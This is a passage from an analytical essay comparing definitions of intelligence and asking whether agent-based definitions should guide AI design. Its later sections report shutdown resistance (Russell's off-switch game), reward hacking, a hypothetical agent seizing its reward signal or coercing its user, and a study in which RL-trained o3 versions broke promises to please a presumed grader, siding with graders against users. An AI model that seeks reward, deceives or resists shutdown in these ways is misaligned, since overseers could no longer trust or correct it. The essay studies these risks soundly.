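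On this view, a system that acts only when asked could still be an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that ability-profile definitions leave out autonomous agency without specifying whether performance on request is enough. A few of the test items do involve agency. Planning is worth 1% of the score, and an example question asks for a travel plan that meets certain conditions. Another 1% is for working out a hidden rule from feedback on one's own guesses, which is a small environment with reward. GPT-5 scored zero on it. One of the memory tasks is to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time".

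The equal weights are harder to defend than the list. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that scoring 90% on speed adds 9 points to a system's total even if it cannot retain anything new, and asks whether such a system could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency" across abilities, because a severe weakness in one usually impairs a person as a whole. It compares models under a range of averaging rules, and the choice of rule can greatly change the total. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

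Chollet would exclude much of what the text predictor does best. He argues that tests of general AI should leave out reading, writing and other abilities that people acquire through experience, since these are hard to tell apart from skills.

### Systems without a central agent

The definitions so far still assess one system at a time. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, question the agent more directly. They divide systems into three groups:

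- Agentic systems are AI systems that give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, such as language models with tools.
- Agential systems are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves. At present only living things qualify.
- Non-agentic systems are tools that carry out instructions without giving an impression of agency.

They argue that researchers have modelled the agent on people. A language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and they think saying that it has beliefs or makes plans adds nothing precise to a description of those operations. They suggest thinking of it as a powerful system for completing patterns. This suits a bare text predictor very well, but the general argument would also rule out useful descriptions of people. One could describe a brain as cells exchanging signals, and we would still need other terms to say what a person is trying to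 do.

Collective behaviour provides one of the better arguments for defining intelligence without an agent. Ant colonies and schools of fish solve problems through simple interactions between their members, with no central controller and no member that understands the whole. If intelligence can arise this way, researchers who look for a single unit with its own goals and model of the world may overlook it.

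Gardner and Baulin support their case with a map of 98 concepts from the literature they reviewed, in which the criticism that AI research is too human-centred is among the most influential. The map shows what researchers discuss, but popular criticisms can be wrong. Gardner and Baulin also use "agential systems" in two ways, first for organisms that maintain themselves and later for any system whose intelligence emerges from its parts. They do not define intelligence themselves. They accept that agent models remain useful for some purposes, and warn against abandoning them before a well-tested alternative exists.

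Most of this criticism does not apply to Legg and Hutter's thin notion of an agent, because a policy π need not have beliefs or a central controller, or resemble a person. Chen mentions slime moulds that find the shortest path through a maze. If we draw the boundary around the mould and treat food as reward, the mould has a policy and a value in that maze, although no part of it controls the rest. An ant colony can have a score in the same way.

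The criticism still applies to the measure's boundary between agent and environment and to its use of reward. Someone has to draw the boundary, and it may be artificial for a system that constantly exchanges material with its surroundings. Gardner and Baulin also list reward-based choice among the assumptions that researchers borrow from theories of human behaviour, and Υ depends on reward. A colony that regulates its temperature very well would score no higher for it in an environment that rewarded something else. Using the formula therefore requires an examiner to express success as a single number, even though intelligent systems need not resemble people.

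### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan keep the agent and argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They define grounding as the process that gives symbols meaning by tying them consistently to things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space.

Ma and Narayanan count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models can predict without it, but motivation does need grounding because an agent that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state to another. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, and learning from experience requires feedback about which results are good. All of this can happen in a digital environment. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a set sum online by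 a deadline. It sells code fixes, compares what each kind of work pays and asks a cooperative human to handle identity checks.

The text predictor has only one of the four properties, so it isn't intelligent by this definition. But Ma and Narayanan do not quite show that an intelligent system needs the other three. They argue that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each of five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. That makes the properties sufficient. To show that grounding is also necessary, they would have to rule out other ways of satisfying the definitions. For example, a look-up table can have a very high Υ even though it learns nothing and has no motives.

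Their argument explains well what the predictor lacks, though. In the environment that rewards wrong guesses, the predictor has complete information about the characters but no basis for preferring any result. The reward gives that basis to an agent that responds to it, even if the agent has no body.

### Comparing the definitions

The table applies Carnap's four standards. Gardner and Baulin are absent because they offer no definition to compare.

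| Definition | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Good, but accepts look-up tables | High once someone chooses a reference machine | Many theorems, rough tests | Short formula, difficult mathematics |
| Prediction alone | Poor, since weather forecasts qualify | High | Cheap and repeatable tests | High |
| Chen | Good | Low, with no rule for combining its two parts | Mostly untried | Fairly high |
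| Chollet | Good for quick learners, poor for experts | High on paper, but prior knowledge is hard to measure | Encourages tests with unfamiliar tasks | Moderate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Very good for people, poor for unfamiliar minds | Moderate, since graders use judgement | Good at locating weaknesses | Low |
| Ma and Narayanan | Good | Low, with no way to measure degrees | Mostly untried | Fairly high |

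Chen rates the Extended Predictive Hypothesis above its rivals on everything except simplicity. This is too favourable, because "benefit" is at least as vague as "goals", and Legg and Hutter turned goals into numbers. Chen also reports a 2018 survey in which 56% of respondents endorsed Wang's definition, the highest figure among nine definitions. Wang defines intelligence as a kind of adaptation, so many researchers apparently do connect intelligence with how a system deals with its surroundings, though they are far from agreeing on a definition.

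Only the definition of intelligence as prediction avoids both goals and actions, and it fits ordinary use worst, which counts in favour of agent-based definitions. But the text predictor is a difficult case for them too, because many people would call a program intelligent if it could continue any proof or legal argument correctly, whether or not it cared about the result. "Intelligence" may cover both knowing what will happen and using that knowledge to act, much as Carnap found that "probability" covered both evidential support and frequency. If so, reporting the two separately would be clearer than looking for a single score. A system with a low Υ could understand very little, or it could understand a great deal and do nothing with it, and a developer would need to know which.

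## Whether the agent concept is a good guide to building AI

A developer planning a new system has to decide whether it should act at all, and the definition of intelligence the developer has in mind can influence that decision. Russell and Subramanian wrote that the property researchers choose to study "determines the nature of the field". They cite Jon Doyle's 1983 proposal to define AI itself as the computational study of rational behaviour. The argument from definition to design has two premises and a conclusion:

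- Intelligence is success at achieving goals across a wide range of environments.
- AI researchers aim to build intelligent systems.
- AI researchers should therefore build systems that pursue goals across a wide range of environments.

The conclusion goes beyond the premises. Block's look-up table would achieve goals in many environments without pursuing anything, so someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition could still look for other ways to get the same results. The second premise is also doubtful, because people may want useful or safe machines more than intelligent ones. Even a good description of the result may not help much in finding a way to produce it.

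### From a definition to a method

Russell and Subramanian thought a definition of intelligence should help designers, and that perfect rationality had not done so. Its theory assumed computing power that nobody had, so people who built AI systems often ignored it and relied on trial and error. McCarthy believed researchers should first work out what a program could do in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian say he was probably right about the early years. But they doubt the field would have taken this approach if researchers had already known how many problems no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

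Chess gives some support to both sides. The ideal program would search every line of play to the end. A position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players, so there are roughly 10^123 lines, too many to search. Programmers instead stopped the search early and used a formula to estimate who was winning. Looking four moves ahead takes only 1.5 million lines. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with a much faster and more selective version of this method, so an ideal that could never be built did lead to a successful program. But the formula did not come from the ideal, since a complete search would not need one, and people spent years adjusting it. In Go, where a position has about 250 legal moves, programs using the same approach played weakly for decades. AlphaGo succeeded in 2016 with neural networks that had learned which moves to consider and how to judge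 a position.

Work that starts from AIXI has a similar record on a smaller scale. Hutter (2012) reviews the theory's first ten years in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* and credits it with significant contributions to practical as well as philosophical questions. The most direct practical contribution is MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learned to play several simple games. David Silver, one of its inventors, later led the AlphaGo team, but AlphaGo was not an approximation of AIXI.

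In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs, hoping that the networks would come to resemble Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other prediction tasks. The researchers used the theory to choose the training data, but the networks themselves came from ordinary machine learning.

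Approximating AIXI is therefore a workable way to design small systems, and comparing a system with AIXI helps researchers see what its shortcuts give up. But neither AIXI nor bounded optimality has been the starting point for the most capable systems. Russell argues that researchers can make progress on bounded optimality by first finding the best program for very restricted machines and environments, then working up from there. However, a restricted case such as a mail sorter is much simpler than a language model, and nobody has proved that any leading AI model is the best program its hardware could run.

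### Whose goals the machine pursues

Russell would no longer want researchers to build what the original argument recommends, even with a reliable method. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he describes a "standard model" that AI shares with economics, statistics and control theory, and that his own textbook had taught to a generation of students. In this model, people give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective.

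Russell objects that people cannot state their objectives completely. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A badly chosen objective does more harm in a more capable machine, which finds more extreme ways to satisfy it. Such a machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Russell's example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

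Russell proposes that we should want machines to be beneficial, which means that their actions achieve our objectives instead of theirs. The machine starts out uncertain what our objectives are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. One can write its estimate of how well a policy π will do as

B(π) = Σ P(θ) V(π, θ), summed over every set of preferences θ that people might have

Here P(θ) is the probability that θ describes people's real preferences, given what the machine has seen them do, and V(π, θ) is how well policy π would satisfy the preferences θ describes. The machine chooses the policy with the highest B.

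The formula looks like the one for Υ, but the machine never receives V as a reward. A cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor gains nothing under Russell's proposal, because the sensor is only a source of information about a room that people want clean. The proposal partly returns to Russell's work with Subramanian, where the utility function also lay outside the agent, but now the machine explicitly represents its uncertainty about that function.

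That uncertainty can give the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 30 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and the owner knows which.

| What the robot does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan at once | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
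| Proposes the plan and lets the owner switch it off | 30 | 0 | 18 |

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the "off-switch game". But if the owner chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, the average from asking falls to 18 − 26e, so a robot that expects the owner to be wrong more than about 31% of the time will go ahead without asking. It also gains nothing from asking once it is certain that the plan is good. Critics such as Ryan Carey have pointed out that a machine with a mistaken model of people could become certain of the wrong thing and stop deferring to them. Russell's approach therefore requires machines to stay uncertain for as long as they might be wrong, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

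This criticism undermines the premise that AI researchers should aim for intelligence, but it is compatible with Legg and Hutter's definition, since a machine can be very intelligent and still do great harm. Russell's machine is also still an agent that pursues a goal, and it would have to do so in a wide range of environments.

### Services and a scientist that does not act

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not take the form of an agent. It could instead be a collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and is finished. Other services could design a bridge, check the design for faults or write software. Some could develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any part of it having a long-term goal of its own.

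A single service would have a very low Υ, for the same reason Deep Blue does. The collection could score highly if something passed each new problem to the right service, and the whole arrangement would then count as an agent in Legg and Hutter's thin sense. Drexler could accept this, because his concern is with the goals of the parts and who connects them. If people choose the tasks and inspect the results, their decisions are part of the arrangement's policy.

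In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more specific design called Scientist AI. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and a system that uses those theories to answer questions. It gives its answers as probabilities and has no goals in the world. In Legg and Hutter's framework, this is close to AIXI without the planning, because Scientist AI would weigh possible explanations of the data but would not use them to plan actions.

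Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI, a predictor that does not act, for research and as a guardrail for AI systems that do. For example, if an agent asks to delete a set of old files and Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm, a rule that blocks any action above 1% would stop the deletion. The predictor is useful here even though it has no goals. But the agent, the predictor and the rule together still form an agent, so the guardrail can make an agent safer without making agents unnecessary.

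A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which of a thousand actions would make the most money, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the asking. Bengio's proposal would still be an advance if it produced a predictor with no hidden aims, because any goals would then come from people who could be identified and held responsible, though they could still choose bad goals.

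### The pressure to let systems act

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents for two reasons. First, agents have an economic advantage. A program that recommends trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, so a rival that trades on its own will be faster and cheaper. Second, choosing actions helps a system learn and think. A system has to decide which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop, and one that learns to make these decisions well will outperform one that does not.

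A guessing game shows how much such choices can matter. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and a learner tries to identify it by finding out whether it is greater than other numbers. A learner that chooses those numbers can halve the range each time and needs at most ten comparisons. If the numbers are drawn at random, the learner needs about 1,500 comparisons on average.

The second argument shows less than it seems to, because a learner that picks its own questions is acting but need not be able to spend money or run a company. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, whose lowest point is a system that can act only as its user dictates. A designer can allow a system some choices and withhold others. The economic argument is harder to answer because each restriction has a disadvantage that a competitor might avoid.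 But that argument is a prediction about what companies will build, and it gives them no reason to think they should build it.

David Silver and Richard Sutton think the agent concept is a good guide to building AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that AI systems had learned most of what they could from human writing and that further progress would come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Their example was AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then produced around 100 million more by trying to prove statements and checking the results.

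In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton applied McCarthy's definition of intelligence to language models. He said that they lacked a goal, since predicting the next word does not change the world, and that intelligence requires one. He was arguing almost entirely from a definition of intelligence to a conclusion about how to build AI. His account fairly describes the text predictor that would go on guessing correctly in an environment that rewarded wrong guesses. But many people would still call an excellent predictor intelligent, and Sutton cannot prove them wrong by citing a definition.

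Proofs are unusually well suited to learning from experience because a computer can check them. Silver and Sutton also imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. A reader who commented on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training shapes AI models, considered what a very powerful agent might do with that reward. It might suggest exercise routines and cheer the user on, or it might force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, or take control of the reward signal and ignore the user. Silver and Sutton's answer to such problems is that the user's feedback can change which measurements count. This brings their position closer to Russell's, but the feedback helps only if the user notices the problem while the agent can still be corrected.

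### Predictors trained to act

The leading AI models now combine the two approaches. As Nathan Lambert explains in his lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text from the web, then train it on higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in about a million environments, often using tools, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

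The balance between prediction and reinforcement learning has changed very quickly. Lambert compares the hours of graphics processor time that developers spent on each for three models.

| Model | Date | Training to predict | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
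| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 (estimate) |

These figures somewhat overstate the share of reinforcement learning, because processors do less calculation per hour while a model is generating its attempts, but the trend is clear. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training to predict fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and related training rose from 5% to 55%.

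Supporters of agents can point out that developers have moved toward building them, as Gwern predicted and Silver and Sutton recommended. But unlike AIXI, which starts from nothing, these agents began as predictors of human text, which gave them knowledge that would have taken far longer to acquire by trial and error. An agent that had to discover arithmetic, English and computer programming from rewards alone would almost never solve a programming task, so it would have few successes to learn from.

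This is somewhat encouraging for Drexler and Bengio, because it shows how much ability comes from prediction without goals. But most of the effort no longer goes into prediction, which makes their proposals harder to put into practice. Lambert is unsure whether a pure predictor, with almost no training in step-by-step reasoning, still exists even inside the laboratories. Anyone building Scientist AI from a current model might first have to make sure that its later training had not given it goals of its own.

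### What the training favours

Reinforcement learning resembles Legg and Hutter's measure because it favours models that collect reward in many environments. Developers hope a model will earn reward by learning to do what people ask, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its attempts, will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that went round in circles collecting points. That was reward hacking, but the program had no concept of reward. A model could also seek reward while behaving exactly as intended, for example if it considered cheating on a programming test but did the work properly because it decided the grader would probably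 notice.

This makes reward-seeking hard to detect from behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the task itself because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

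They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities and including no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

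The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless preferences about programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions more often sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties, so the training had not simply made them more responsive to any stated preference. The strength of the trend varied considerably between sets of tasks.

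One training run cannot show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

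### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of when reward-seeking should spread. In each attempt at a task, an AI either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Training makes the approach that earns more reward more common, but it also improves both approaches, so an early advantage can disappear. A change in one environment partly carries over to others.

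Suppose a model starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, and this earns more reward than its task-specific skills do. Each round of training in an environment raises the odds of this reasoning in that environment by 1%. After 100 rounds, the task-specific skills catch up. With a single environment, the model would by then be reasoning about reward in just under 3% of its attempts. Suppose instead that there are 100 other environments, and training in each of them raises the odds by a further 0.1% per round. The odds then grow by 11% per round, and the model reasons about reward in half of its attempts after 44 rounds, long before the task-specific skills catch up.

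The example assumes that reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than task-specific skills do. *Physics of RL* makes similar assumptions and calls several of them unrealistic, including the sharp division of attempts into two types. One reader replied that arithmetic also carries over very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of general skills, not only reward-seeking.

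Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a more formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers could use such measurements to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about these pressures. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reward-seeking might also spread because a single goal for every situation is simple, and training may tend towards simple solutions.

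An agent can also learn a goal that nobody chose, even from a reward that works in training. Højmark and colleagues recall a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, because the coin was usually there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the training environments strongly influenced what the agents later pursued.

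### How far the resemblance to Υ goes

To score highly on Υ, an agent has to find out what each environment rewards and do it. An agent that works out what the grader rewards is doing the same thing across a developer's training environments. If variety favours that strategy, then the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition helps produce it.

Suppose one model seeks reward and another does what the user wants. They behave identically in the nine-tenths of environments where the grader rewards what the user wants, and each earns 0.9 there. In the remaining tenth, the grader rewards something else, so the reward-seeker earns 1 and the faithful model earns 0. If all environments have equal weight, the reward-seeker scores 0.91 overall and the faithful model 0.81. Υ would rank them the same way if its weights were similar. Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they set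 out to measure intelligence, and that faithfulness to the user is a different virtue. But a developer who used Υ as a target would then be training for intelligence when they should be training for faithfulness.

But the resemblance is limited. Developers choose their million environments because they are useful or convenient. Their training is therefore closer to Goertzel's measure, which weights environments by how likely an agent is to meet them, than to a sum over all computable environments. Training also doesn't guarantee how a model gets its reward. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training environment without any concept of reward.

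The most important difference is that Legg and Hutter's agent receives a reward with every percept for as long as it runs, while a language model usually receives none when people use it. Training has already used rewards to change the model, and a reward-seeking model has to guess what a grader would want. Højmark and colleagues warn that when no grader is present, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to its developers' intentions. Υ does not measure behaviour in this situation, because an environment without rewards adds nothing to any agent's score.

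Adding more environments may not solve the problem, since a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score as well there as a model that means well. Developers can make the grader's judgement match their intentions more closely, and they can test what a model does when it believes that the grader's judgement and their intentions differ. The second approach relies on treating the model as having beliefs and aims. Gardner and Baulin object to such terms and call the agency of language models a "facade". Yet the hypothesis that o3 was trying to please its grader gave reason to expect a 78-point change in how often it broke its promises, which a list of the numbers inside o3 would not have done.
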